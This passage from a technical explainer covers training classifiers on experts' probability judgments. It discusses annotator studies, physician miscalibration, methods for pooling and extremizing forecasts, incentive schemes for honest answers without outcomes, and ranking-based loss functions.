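Collins and colleagues tested whether detailed answers from a few people could replace votes from many. They used images from CIFAR-10, a counterpart of CIFAR-100 with ten classes, such as trucks and frogs. An existing dataset had votes from about 51 annotators for each image. They recruited 248 people online and collected about six answers for each of 1,000 images. They chose most of these images because earlier annotators had disagreed about them.

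Annotators named the most likely of the ten classes and gave its probability. They could also name a second class with its own probability and rule out any classes they were sure were wrong. The researchers spread the leftover probability over the classes that remained possible. They also asked annotators to consider how 100 other annotators might respond, which can make answers more representative but makes it unclear whether a probability is the annotator's own belief or a predicted vote share.

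To compare labels made from votes with labels made from probabilities, the researchers trained image classifiers on 7,000 images, of which 900 had soft labels and the rest had ordinary hard labels. They measured cross-entropy against the vote shares for 3,000 other images. Training with only hard labels gave a loss of 2.026. Averaged votes lowered it to 1.325 and averaged probabilities to 1.369. When each training step used one randomly chosen annotator's answer, the losses were 1.293 for votes and 1.281 for probabilities. The differences between votes and probabilities are within the margin of error, so training on six people's probabilities worked about as well as training on 51 people's votes.

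The advantage was clearer when there were few annotators. With one annotator per image, classifiers trained on probabilities had a loss of 12.57 on images altered to cause misclassification, compared with 19.20 for those trained on votes.

But the probabilities took longer to collect. The median time was 32 seconds for a probability answer and 1.8 seconds for a vote, so six answers took about 192 seconds per image and 51 votes took about 92. A developer who can hire any number of people online is therefore probably better off collecting votes. One who depends on a handful of cardiac-arrest specialists can't get that many votes, and would do better to ask each specialist for probabilities.

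Collins and colleagues also removed parts of the answers to see which parts mattered. The table shows estimated times for six annotators, assuming each part of an answer took equally long.

| Information used from each annotator | Seconds per image | Loss against vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Top class with its probability | 77 | 1.320 |
| Top two classes, no probabilities | 77 | 1.300 |
| Top two classes with probabilities | 154 | 1.287 |
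| The same, plus impossible classes | 192 | 1.281 |

The full answers had the lowest loss, but all four losses are within the margin of error of one another. Much of the benefit may come simply from learning which second class an annotator had in mind.

The test measures how well the classifiers reproduce human uncertainty, not how accurate they are. It also provides little evidence about experts, because the annotators were members of the public. Their top choice matched the recorded class about 84% of the time, but naming the object in a photograph is a different skill from estimating the chance that a patient will wake from a coma.

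### Errors that more labels do not remove

An overconfident expert gives probabilities that are too extreme. Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023) reprints the abstract of a 1981 review, which concludes that people are overconfident on most tasks and more so on harder ones. When people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, 20 to 50% of the true values fell outside. The Denver forecasters with fixed ranges were also overconfident, by 14 points. Overconfidence makes high training labels too high and low ones too low, but a model trained on them can still have an excellent AUC.

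Neglecting base rates causes a different error. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 American physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants for *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. One question described a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people and a test that catches every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The median answer for the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people, the one who is ill tests positive and so do about 50 who are healthy.

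The practitioners also estimated probabilities for patients described in a few sentences. Morgan and colleagues compared these estimates with ranges that a panel of physicians derived from published research.

| Condition | Median estimate before testing | Published evidence | Median estimate after a positive test | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
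| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

For pneumonia, most of the error was already in the practitioners' estimates before the test. A positive chest X-ray multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 2.6. This raises a starting probability of 33%, in the middle of the published range, to 56%. It raises the practitioners' starting estimate of 80% to 91%, close to the 95% they reported. Labels with this error overstate the odds by roughly the same factor whether the test is positive or negative, so a single correction could fix them. The mammogram estimates are harder to correct because the median was 5% both before the test and after a negative result, although a negative mammogram should lower the probability several-fold. A model trained on those estimates would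 barely change its prediction after a negative mammogram, and lowering all its predictions would not restore the missing information.

Physicians may handle base rates better in a clinic than in written problems. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published in 1981) collected estimates from physicians treating outpatients with possible pneumonia. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they responded to differences in how informative the symptoms were and appeared to use base rates correctly. Estimates like these could teach a model which patients are at higher risk, even though the probabilities are too high.

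The size of the overestimate also varies. In *Healthcare providers consistently overestimate the diagnostic probability of ventilator-associated pneumonia*, the median estimate of the baseline risk was 20%, against 16% in the published evidence. The size may vary partly because people judge frequency by what they have seen. Surgeons from high-mortality specialties estimated the death rate for a hospital's whole surgical service at more than double the estimate from surgeons in low-mortality specialties. A correction that works for one disease or one group of experts may therefore be badly wrong for another.

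Answers can also be too close to 50%, partly because some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know. In the survey by Morgan and colleagues, the median estimate of the probability of pneumonia after a negative chest X-ray was 50%, compared with 10–19% in published evidence. Some of those answers may have meant "don't know", but not all, since 72.5% of the practitioners said they would still prescribe antibiotics. A developer can't tell from a label of 0.5 which the expert meant, but a "don't know" option would let the developer leave out cases on which an expert has no opinion.

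When a question has several options, the corresponding error is a pull toward equal shares. Suppose a form lists pneumonia, heart failure, asthma and "other", and a physician with no strong opinion gives each 25%. If the form instead splits pneumonia into bacterial, viral and fungal, there are six options, and equal shares double the total label for pneumonia to 50%. Organisers can detect this error without outcomes by giving two random groups of experts different versions of the list and comparing the totals.

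Experts' relative errors are largest when the true probability is very small. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports how likely 414 family physicians in Istanbul thought three cancers were before any test. The median estimate was 10% for breast cancer, where the evidence indicated 0.2%. It was 5% for cervical cancer, where the evidence indicated 0.01%, and 5% for colorectal cancer, where it indicated 0.06%. In a screening programme for 100,000 women with the same risk of cervical cancer, a model trained on these estimates would predict 5,000 cases instead of 10. An answer scale with steps such as 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 would let experts express the right order of magnitude if they know it.

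Finally, experts may report a probability they don't believe because one kind of mistake would hurt them more than another. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. The company's probabilities were too high overall, especially from April to September, and it artificially avoided saying 50%. It probably aimed high because viewers resent unexpected rain more than carrying an umbrella they didn't need, though the forecasts alone can't prove this. Physicians have a similar reason to overestimate the probability of disease, since they are usually blamed more for missing a case of pneumonia than for prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic.

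A physician who overstates a risk to protect herself produces labels that look just like those of a physician who overestimates the base rate, but the remedies differ. Showing the cautious physician the true frequency won't help if she already knows it. It may help to ask her for the probability separately from the treatment decision, keep her answers out of her personnel file, or pay her for accuracy.

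### Experts who learn the outcome and experts who don't

Weather forecasters show that people can give calibrated probabilities. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American programmes that forecasters could do this for both rain and temperature. The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* quotes figures from the book *Risk Intelligence* that compare forecasters with physicians. When forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained almost 90% of the time, but when physicians gave a 90% chance of pneumonia, only about 15% of the patients had it.

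Differences in feedback are an obvious explanation for why some experts judge probabilities better than others. A weather forecaster learns by the next day whether it rained. A physician who prescribes antibiotics may never learn whether the patient had pneumonia, because many patients would have recovered anyway. Political experts often wait years for an outcome and can then dispute what it means. Philip Tetlock studied 284 of them from the 1980s to 2003. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not.

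The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because forecasters also have computer guidance and reliable base rates, and they answer the same few questions every day. Feedback also doesn't guarantee improvement. Fifty-six paediatricians at different stages of training estimated the chance of positive results for 392 chest X-rays and 595 throat cultures. Those with more training were better calibrated on the X-rays, but calibration on the cultures did not improve steadily with training, even though both tests produce a result.

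Feedback also matters in theory, even for an expert who reasons perfectly. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems about when someone with consistent beliefs should expect to be calibrated. If she learns each outcome before making the next forecast, she should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, she should expect to be calibrated on cases that look alike to her only if she regards their outcomes as independent, so that learning some of them would not change her estimate for the others.

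Suppose a physician faces 100 similar patients with a new disease and thinks that either 20% or 60% of such patients will die, with both rates equally likely. Given what she knows, the right probability for each patient is 40%. Yet she can be almost sure that 40% is wrong for the group, because the true rate is 20 points higher or lower. With feedback, she could learn which rate is right from the first dozen or so patients. Without it, she answers 40% all 100 times. A model trained on her labels would have a 20-point bias, and four to six outcomes would be as informative about the death rate as all 100 labels. Better questions could not correct this error, because it comes from uncertainty that all the cases share.

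The lack of outcomes that leads developers to ask experts also deprives the experts of feedback, which is a problem for the whole method. Sometimes the experts get misleading feedback, which may be worse. For example, when a patient dies after doctors withdraw life support, the death seems to confirm their prediction that the patient would not recover. After twenty years of such cases, a specialist could be more confident but no better calibrated.

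Practice on other questions can replace only some of the missing feedback. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that training improved people's calibration, but the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training. Choosing experts who are already well calibrated might therefore help more than training the rest, if the questions used to select them closely resemble the ones they will later be asked.

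Longer horizons make calibration harder even for people with good feedback. When the two Denver forecasters who chose their own ranges looked 24 hours ahead instead of 12, they widened their 50% ranges only from 6.1°F to 6.4°F. At 24 hours, those ranges contained the temperature just 39% of the time. The probabilities in American seasonal outlooks from 1995 to 1998, issued up to a year ahead, were systematically off because the outlooks used 1961–1990 as their baseline and the later years were warmer and wetter. But the forecasters could still tell which seasons and regions were more likely to be warm or wet, since the outcomes they gave higher probabilities happened more often.

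The same could happen to forecasts about AI that run to 2030 or 2040, such as those of the LEAP panel. Its members can get feedback on short-range questions now, but this doesn't show whether their forecasts are well calibrated over fifteen years. Most of the long-range questions also depend on the same few unknowns, such as how fast AI progresses overall. If the panel is wrong about that, it will be wrong in the same direction on many questions, as the physician was with her 100 patients.

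## Combining and rewarding experts when no outcome is available yet

When five physicians judge the same patient, the hospital has five probabilities and must decide what to train on. It can average them, weight some physicians more than others, or keep all five. It can also pay physicians in a way that rewards honest answers, even if nobody will ever learn the outcome. Averaging and weighting reduce noise, but errors that the whole panel shares are much harder to remove without outcomes.

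### Two ways to average

The linear average adds up the experts' probabilities and divides by the number of experts. The main alternative averages their *log-odds* and converts the result, L, back into a probability with 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). The log-odds of an event with probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p), so 50% has log-odds of 0 and 70% has log-odds of 0.85.

If two physicians say 70% and 99%, the linear average is 84.5% and the log-odds average is 94%. The choice of method matters even more for rare events. For answers of 1% and 0.01%, the linear average is about 0.5% and the log-odds average is 0.1%. Log-odds averaging gives more influence to extreme answers. A single answer of exactly 0% or 100% would determine the average regardless of the other answers, so organisers usually replace such answers with something like 0.1% or 99.9%.

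To see what averaging can achieve, suppose that each of m experts reports the true probability plus a bias b, which they all share, and a separate error of her own with standard deviation s. If the separate errors are independent, the expected squared error of the linear average is

b² + s² / m.

This formula has the same form as the earlier one for similar cases, but here m is the number of experts who judge one case, and s includes each expert's personal leaning, such as a habit of answering too high. With b = 0.10 and s = 0.15, the typical error is 18 percentage points for one expert, 12 for five and 10.2 for fifty.

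*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) separated these effects in forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people to forecast geopolitical events. The forecasts it analyzed were made 30 days before each question resolved. Averaging the probabilities of untrained forecasters reduced noise, which improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07. But the averages were also more biased and contained less information than individual forecasts, which made the score about 0.02 worse. Increasing the crowd from 5 people to 75 brought only a small further gain, and the averages were still too close to 50%.

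### Why averages are too timid

Baron and colleagues give two reasons for this pull toward 50% in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). First, probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. An expert who should say 95% can err downward by 20 points but upward by only 5, so random errors lower the average of high probabilities and raise the average of low ones. The median avoids this problem, and the log-odds average arguably does too. Second, each expert keeps her forecast closer to 50% because she knows she lacks some of the evidence, and none of the three methods accounts for the possibility that her colleagues have it.

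Suppose two experts start from a 50% chance that a patient has a disease, and each says 70% after examining evidence. Both kinds of average give 70%, which is correct if the experts looked at the same scan. But if one saw a scan and the other a blood test, and the two tests err independently, the probability of disease is higher than 70%. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, so each test multiplied the starting odds of 1 to 1 by 7/3. Applying both tests multiplies the starting odds by 7/3 twice, which gives odds of 49 to 9, or a probability of about 84%.

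*Extremizing* corrects an average by moving it further from the starting probability, or prior:

corrected log-odds = prior log-odds + a × (average log-odds − prior log-odds)

In the example, a = 1 leaves the answer at 70% and a = 2 gives 84%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) points out that extremizing is more precisely a move away from the prior, though people often describe it as a move toward the nearer of 0 and 100%. If 10% of similar patients have the disease and two experts with independent evidence both say 30%, the right answer is 62%. Pushing their average away from 50% with a = 2 would give 16%.

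Real experts usually share some of their evidence, so the best factor lies between the two cases. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) asked 376 people online for the probability that each of 1,200 general-knowledge claims was true. Averaging the log-odds gave answers too close to 50%. Adding the log-odds, which is right for fully independent evidence and a prior of 50%, gave answers that were far too confident.

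### Choosing the correction without outcomes

Researchers normally choose the extremizing factor that works best on past questions with known outcomes. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, developed a formula with a single number to fit. It outperformed several widely used methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by over 1,300 experts. A developer without outcomes can't fit this number. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that extremizing gives the organiser an extra number to choose.

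The experts' answers may not reveal the right factor. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a coin drawn from a basket that holds one fair coin and one with two heads. Two people each see one flip of the coin land heads and correctly put the chance that it is two-headed at 2/3. They give the same forecasts whether they saw the same flip or different flips, but the combined probability is 2/3 in the first case and 4/5 in the second.

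A larger group provides some clues, because people with more information tend to give more extreme probabilities and people with the same information tend to agree. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar use these clues to estimate how much each forecaster knows and how much their knowledge overlaps. Suppose N forecasters each use a share δ of all the relevant information and any two have a fraction λ of theirs in common. With a prior of 50%, the model then multiplies the average by

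a = g√(1 − δ) / √(1 − gδ), where g = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ).

The average is multiplied by a on the probit scale, which resembles log-odds. The number g has the same form as the effective number of independent answers in the earlier formula for correlated errors. Suppose five experts each use a tenth of the information and their average is 70%. With no overlap in what they use, a is 6.7 and the average would become more than 99.9%. With half in common, a is 1.7 and the average would become 82%. With complete overlap, a is 1 and the average would stay at 70%. A poor guess about overlap can therefore make the final probability badly wrong.

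They tested the model on 123 events forecast by 44 "superforecasters", whom the Good Judgment Project had selected for their accuracy. Fitted without any outcomes, the model had a Brier score of 0.123, a modest improvement on the log-odds average (0.128) and the linear average (0.132). Always forecasting the overall frequency would have scored 0.152.

How the experts worked can also guide the choice. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) reports that the average forecast of close collaborators needs little extremizing, while forecasts from widely different sources need a lot. Groups that discuss each case, like those in the IDEA protocol, therefore need less extremizing than experts who work alone. The tournament analysis by Satopää and colleagues supports this. It tested a method that extremizes by estimating the forecasters' separate information. The method improved on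 simple averages in most crowds, but did worse than averaging probits when nearly everyone was on the same team, because it counted some of their noise as separate evidence.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, derive a fixed correction to the average of experts' estimates that requires a prior but no outcomes. They assume, roughly, that each additional expert's evidence adds less than the last, and look for the rule with the best worst-case guarantee. Their rule multiplies the distance between the linear average and the prior by a constant that approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. With five experts, it guarantees at least 41% of the improvement over the prior that someone with all the experts' evidence could achieve, while plain averaging guarantees 34%. Without a known prior, no method can guarantee more than 36%. The rule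 is meant for estimates of any quantity, so its output needs a cap when the estimates are probabilities. With a factor of 1.73, a prior of 50% and an average of 90% would give 119%.

Extremizing makes shared bias worse. The American practitioners' median estimate for pneumonia was already far too high at 80%, and doubling its log-odds would raise it to 94%.

A model's inputs also affect whether its labels need extremizing. Suppose the model in the two-expert example sees neither the scan nor the blood test. If both experts are calibrated and use everything the model does see, their linear average meets the earlier condition for a sound target, and the model learns the correct rate without extremizing. If the model sees both tests, however, neither expert has used everything the model sees. The model would then learn 70% for patients whose true chance is 84%, and extremizing would help.

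### Weighting experts by seed questions

Organisers can give more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers only the organisers know. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's classical model. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives three estimates, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will be below her lowest estimate, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above her highest.

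Her calibration score is the p-value from a statistical test of whether her record fits those percentages. Her information score is higher when her ranges are narrower. Her weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score is below a cutoff. The organisers choose the cutoff that makes the combined answer score best on the seeds.

The resulting weights can be very unequal. Suppose that on ten seeds, two true values fall outside one expert's 90% ranges and six fall outside another's, split evenly between the high and low sides. The first expert's calibration score is 0.83 and the second's is 0.0018. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about 460 times as much weight. Weights based on the Brier score differ much less. If each weight is one minus the expert's average Brier score, experts who score 0.10 and 0.30 get weights of 0.9 and 0.7.

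Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the classical model in 2017 on 33 professional studies from the preceding decade. True values for the target questions were rarely available, so they set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combined calibration and information. But the advantage came from narrower ranges, and calibration on the held-out seeds was worse than with equal weights. For training labels, narrower ranges may not make up for worse calibration, because a model can average out noise in the labels but will learn any bias.

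This test shows that skill on some seeds predicts skill on other seeds, but the target questions may be quite different. The comatose patients who could serve as seeds are mostly clear cases, and AI forecasts that resolve within months don't test judgment about 2040. Seeds are most useful when they resemble the target questions in subject, difficulty and time horizon.

### Inferring reliability from agreement

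In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each annotator's error rates without knowing any true answers. It works because accurate annotators agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do, provided their errors are independent.

The simplest case has three annotators who judge yes-or-no claims, with half the claims true and each annotator equally accurate on true and false ones. Let c be twice an annotator's accuracy minus 1, so that it is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Let m₁₂ be twice the share of claims on which annotators 1 and 2 agree, minus 1. If their errors are independent, m₁₂ = c₁c₂, and the same holds for the other pairs. Solving the three equations gives

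c₁ = √(m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃).

Suppose the first two annotators agree on 74% of claims, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Then m₁₂ = 0.48, m₁₃ = 0.32 and m₂₃ = 0.24, so c₁ = 0.8 and the first annotator is 90% accurate. The other two are 80% and 70% accurate. The calculation also assumes that the annotators do better than guessing, since annotators who were 10%, 20% and 30% accurate would produce the same agreement rates.

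The method fails badly when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose two of them trained together and always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, while a third works independently and is right 90% of the time. The formula rates the first two as 100% accurate and the third as only 66% accurate. Collecting more claims would make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

Stinson and colleagues extended the idea from yes-or-no verdicts to probabilities. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which claims are true and estimating how each person tends to rate true and false claims. The table shows how often each method put a claim on the correct side of 50% when each claim had many ratings.

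| Method | Uses known answers? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen person | No | 62% |
| Majority vote | No | about 70% |
| Linear average | No | about 75% |
| Log-odds average | No | about 77% |
| Log-odds average after correcting each person's calibration | Yes, for 600 other claims | about 82% |
| Reliability model | No | about 83% |

The reliability model did as well as a method that used 600 known answers, and better than a Dawid–Skene model given only yes-or-no verdicts. But its probabilities were overconfident because it treated people's errors as independent when they were not. A developer who needs only the likelier answer would not be much affected, but the probabilities would make poor soft labels. Stinson and colleagues fixed the problem with a correction fitted to at most 100 known answers, which worked well on new claims. Each participant had rated hundreds of claims,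 whereas an expert who has judged only three patients provides too little data to estimate her reliability.

### Paying for honest answers

A proper scoring rule can reward honesty only once the outcome is known. Until then, organisers can compare experts' judgments with each other, but paying experts simply to agree encourages them to say what they expect others to say. Economists and computer scientists have looked for payment schemes in which an expert does best by being honest as long as the others are too.

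Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) asks respondents for their own answer and for the share of others they expect to give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share (a geometric mean), so an answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. If 30% of experts say that a finding will replicate and the average prediction was 20%, each of them scores ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Accurate predictions also raise a respondent's score. The reasoning is that people should treat their own opinion as evidence that others share it, and so expect it to be more common than the group predicts. This assumes a large group of rational people with the same prior.

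In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the truth serum in a survey of 2,155 psychologists about questionable research practices. They told some respondents that honest answers would increase a charity donation calculated with the truth serum. In this group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the rest. Nobody knows the true rate, but few people would confess falsely, so the higher figure is probably closer to it.

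Asking the same two questions can sometimes correct an error that most of a group shares. Many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also tend to expect most people to get it wrong, so more people answer "Harrisburg" than the group predicted. In 2017, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy reported that choosing such "surprisingly popular" answers produced 21% fewer errors than majority vote. The method depends on some respondents knowing both the truth and the common mistake, which may not be the case when all physicians overestimate the probability of a disease.

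*Peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, requires only an expert's own report. Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being sound, and two reviewers each have independent evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. If the first reports favourable evidence, the organiser calculates a 68% chance that the second will too, and pays the first according to how well this 68% predicts the second's report. If both are honest, the first has an expected Brier score of 0.218. Lying would raise it to 0.347, and lower scores earn more. But if both reviewers always report favourable evidence, whatever they saw, each scores 0.102, so they would earn more by colluding than by telling the truth.

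In a 2014 experiment by Xi Alice Gao and colleagues, participants in a repeated online game with peer-prediction payments learned to coordinate on uninformative reports, while most of those who played without such payments were consistently honest. Payment schemes can therefore do harm if experts would have been honest anyway.

*Reciprocal scoring*, from Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock (2021), asks forecasters to predict the forecasts of another skilled group. In a test on questions that later resolved, forecasters paid this way were about as accurate as those paid by outcomes. But a forecaster with private evidence has a reason to hold it back. In the example of the two reviewers, one with favourable evidence believes there is an 80% chance that the finding is sound. She thinks there is a 68% chance that the other will say 80% and a 32% chance that the other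 will say 20%, so her best prediction of the other's answer is 61%. Her best prediction would be closer to her own belief if the second reviewer had more evidence, rising to 74% with five independent pieces of the same quality and 78% with ten.

### Self-resolving prediction markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, build a market on this principle. An ordinary prediction market pays participants according to what happens. A self-resolving market uses its own final forecast in place of the outcome. It works as follows:

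1. Experts arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier forecasts, considers her own evidence and gives a new probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed small probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. When it closes, the last forecast, r, becomes the reference.
4. The last k experts receive a flat fee. An earlier expert who moved the forecast from q₀ to q receives r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)), in whatever unit of money the organisers choose.

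An expert who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.167 if the final forecast is 80%, and loses 0.172 if it is 40%. The organisers would set the chance of closing at 1 in 25 to pay about 20 experts by score and 5 by flat fee.

The gap of k experts prevents manipulation. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which an expert who believes the probability is 49% is followed by someone with very little evidence. If her payment is the expected logarithmic score against that person's forecast, she earns −0.693 by reporting honestly. If she claims 99% instead, she persuades the next person to say about 99% too, and she earns −0.055. When enough independent evidence comes in after her, a false report has little effect on the final forecast.

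They prove that when k is large enough, no expert can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof requires that

- the experts are rational, don't mind financial risk and start from the same known prior
- others can work out an expert's evidence from her forecast
- the experts' evidence is independent once the truth is given
- every expert knows something useful, but nobody's evidence is close to decisive.

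These conditions are hard for a small panel to meet. If each expert's evidence points the right way 80% of the time, the general bound requires 21 later experts to keep an expert's expectation of the final forecast less than one percentage point from her own belief. In a market among the 38 specialists in the cardiac-arrest study, at most 17 could therefore be paid by score.

Lack of independence is an even bigger problem, because people with the same training share errors. Suppose a market on whether a patient has pneumonia stands at 80% when the true chance is 33%. An expert who knows this moves the forecast to 40%, but later experts ignore her and move it back to 80%, where the market closes. She loses 0.33 when paid by the closing forecast, but would have earned 0.51 on average if paid by the outcome. The market rewards agreement with later experts, so an expert who is right can lose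 if the rest of the panel shares a strong bias.

Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. In an *uninformative equilibrium*, all experts give the same number whatever their evidence, and none can gain by deviating alone. Of the experts paid by score, all but the first then earn nothing, so honesty pays better, unlike in the peer-prediction example. In a *switching equilibrium*, experts alternate between 0% and 100% and earn unlimited amounts. This is possible if the organisers score each expert against the person a fixed even number of places later. Scoring everyone against the final forecast prevents it. In a *permutation equilibrium*, everyone swaps "yes" and "no", which pays as much as honesty but would be hard to coordinate. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their market on people and call such tests the most important next step.

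### Pooled labels or separate answers

A developer could also skip pooling and train on each expert's answer as a separate copy of the case. Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, the best prediction is the same as when training on the linear average of the answers, if every case has the same number of answers. If one case has twenty answers and another has two, the first counts ten times as much unless the developer divides each copy's weight by the number of answers to that case.

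Separate copies therefore can't reproduce a log-odds average or an extremized label. With answers of 70% and 99%, they train the model toward 84.5%, even if the log-odds average of 94% would be better. A developer who wants either correction has to pool the answers before training. If a linear average is good enough, pooling and separate copies should give similar results, as they did in the image experiments by Collins and colleagues.

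Whichever labels the model trains on, every answer is worth storing with an identifier for the expert who gave it. An average of 50% might come from five physicians who all said 50%, or from a panel divided between 10% and 90%. These records are also needed to correct each expert's calibration separately. In the study by Stinson and colleagues, this improved accuracy, but applying the same correction to everyone did not. If some outcomes arrive later, a developer needs the original answers to estimate these corrections and pool the labels again.

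## Fitting a classifier to expert probabilities

When an expert has assigned each patient a probability, such as 0.7, a developer can train a model to predict that probability, a yes-or-no label derived from it, or only how the patients rank against one another. Fitting the probabilities produces a model that outputs probabilities directly, but the model also copies any error in the expert's scale. Fitting the ranking uses only the order of the patients and ignores the scale.

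### Ways to use the same label

The most direct method is to train with cross-entropy loss, using the expert's probability as the label. A flexible model then learns to predict the average label for each kind of patient. Squared error on the probability has the same effect, but squared error on the log-odds does not. If half of a group of identical patients are labeled 50% and half are labeled 90%, the average label is 70%, but the average log-odds correspond to 75%. Log-odds regression is also very sensitive to differences between small probabilities, because changing a label from 1% to 0.1% moves the log-odds as far as changing it from 50% to 91%. Its advantage is that a linear model fitted this way can't predict a probability below 0% or above 100%.

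Swapping the label and the model's prediction in the Kullback–Leibler divergence also gives 75% in this example, because the divergence in either direction is zero, its minimum, when the prediction equals the label. Singh and colleagues argue that the reversed version would push a model to put all its probability on the annotators' favourite class, but this is wrong for a single label.

Some software accepts only yes-or-no labels. A developer can then draw hard labels at random from the probabilities, but it is usually better to enter each case twice with different labels and weights. A patient with a 0.7 probability of illness is entered once as ill with a weight of 0.7 and once as healthy with a weight of 0.3. For logistic regression, this gives exactly the soft-label loss. De Vries and Thierens compared the two methods on 17 datasets with a type of support vector machine, and the weighted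 copies gave a higher AUC on every one. Ensembles, which average many models trained on different samples of the soft-labelled data, did better still.

A support vector machine scores each case with a weighted sum of its features and looks for weights that separate the two classes by a clear gap. The same idea works for ranking. Whenever the expert gives patient i a higher probability than patient j, the loss for the pair is

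max(0, 1 − (score of i − score of j)).

This is zero once patient i's score is at least 1 higher, whether the labels were 90% and 10% or 51% and 50%.

Comparing all pairs takes a lot of computation, since 250 patients make 31,125 pairs. Sorting the labels into five equal bins and comparing only patients from different bins leaves 25,000. Requiring instead that each patient's score fall on the correct side of each of the four boundaries between bins takes only 1,000 comparisons. Bins also suit experts who answer in words such as "weakly agree", because the developer doesn't have to assign a number to each phrase.

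Finally, a developer can combine the probability with a hard label. Nguyen (2014), in *Efficient Learning with Soft Label Information and Multiple Annotators*, minimises

B × (loss on hard labels) + C × (loss on the order of the probabilities)

plus a penalty on large weights. Cross-validation, which tests each setting on cases left out of the fitting, selects B and C, so unreliable probabilities can end up with little influence. The hard label here is the expert's own verdict. Adding it can make the model agree more closely with the expert, but it brings in no information about the outcome.

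### When an expert's scale drifts

Suppose an expert's estimates are accurate in January but have drifted 15 points too high by June. Patients with true risks of 20%, 40% and 60% are labelled 20%, 40% and 60% in January, but 35%, 55% and 75% in June. If both months contribute equally, a model fitted to these labels will predict risks 7.5 points too high. If the hospital bought a new blood analyser in the spring and the model has a feature that records which analyser was used, it will learn to add 15 points to the risk of every patient tested on the new one.

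The order within each month is still correct. Across months, only patients whose true risks differ by less than 15 points can end up in the wrong order. For example, a June patient with a true risk of 40% gets a label of 55%, which is still below the 60% of the highest-risk January patient. A developer can avoid these mistakes by comparing only patients from the same month who were labeled by the same expert.

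Bins with fixed boundaries offer less protection. With boundaries at one third and two thirds, the patient with a 20% risk moves from the lowest bin in January to the middle one in June, and the patient with a 60% risk moves from the middle to the top. A small drift affects only patients near a boundary. Bins can also be formed separately for each month, for example by putting the lowest third of that month's labels in one bin. A change that keeps the order of the labels then does not affect the bins, provided that both months have a similar mix of patients.

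However, ranks contain no information about the overall level of risk. If a ranking model gives a patient a score of 2.3, the developer needs outcomes to find out what probability that score corresponds to. Ranking also can't correct errors in the order itself, such as the American practitioners' failure to lower their breast cancer estimates after a negative mammogram.

### Alerts trained on pharmacists' judgments

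Heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, occasionally triggers a dangerous immune reaction called heparin-induced thrombocytopenia (HIT). Quang Nguyen, Hamed Valizadegan and Milos Hauskrecht of the University of Pittsburgh developed their ranking methods in papers from 2011 and 2014 and used them to build an alert for HIT.

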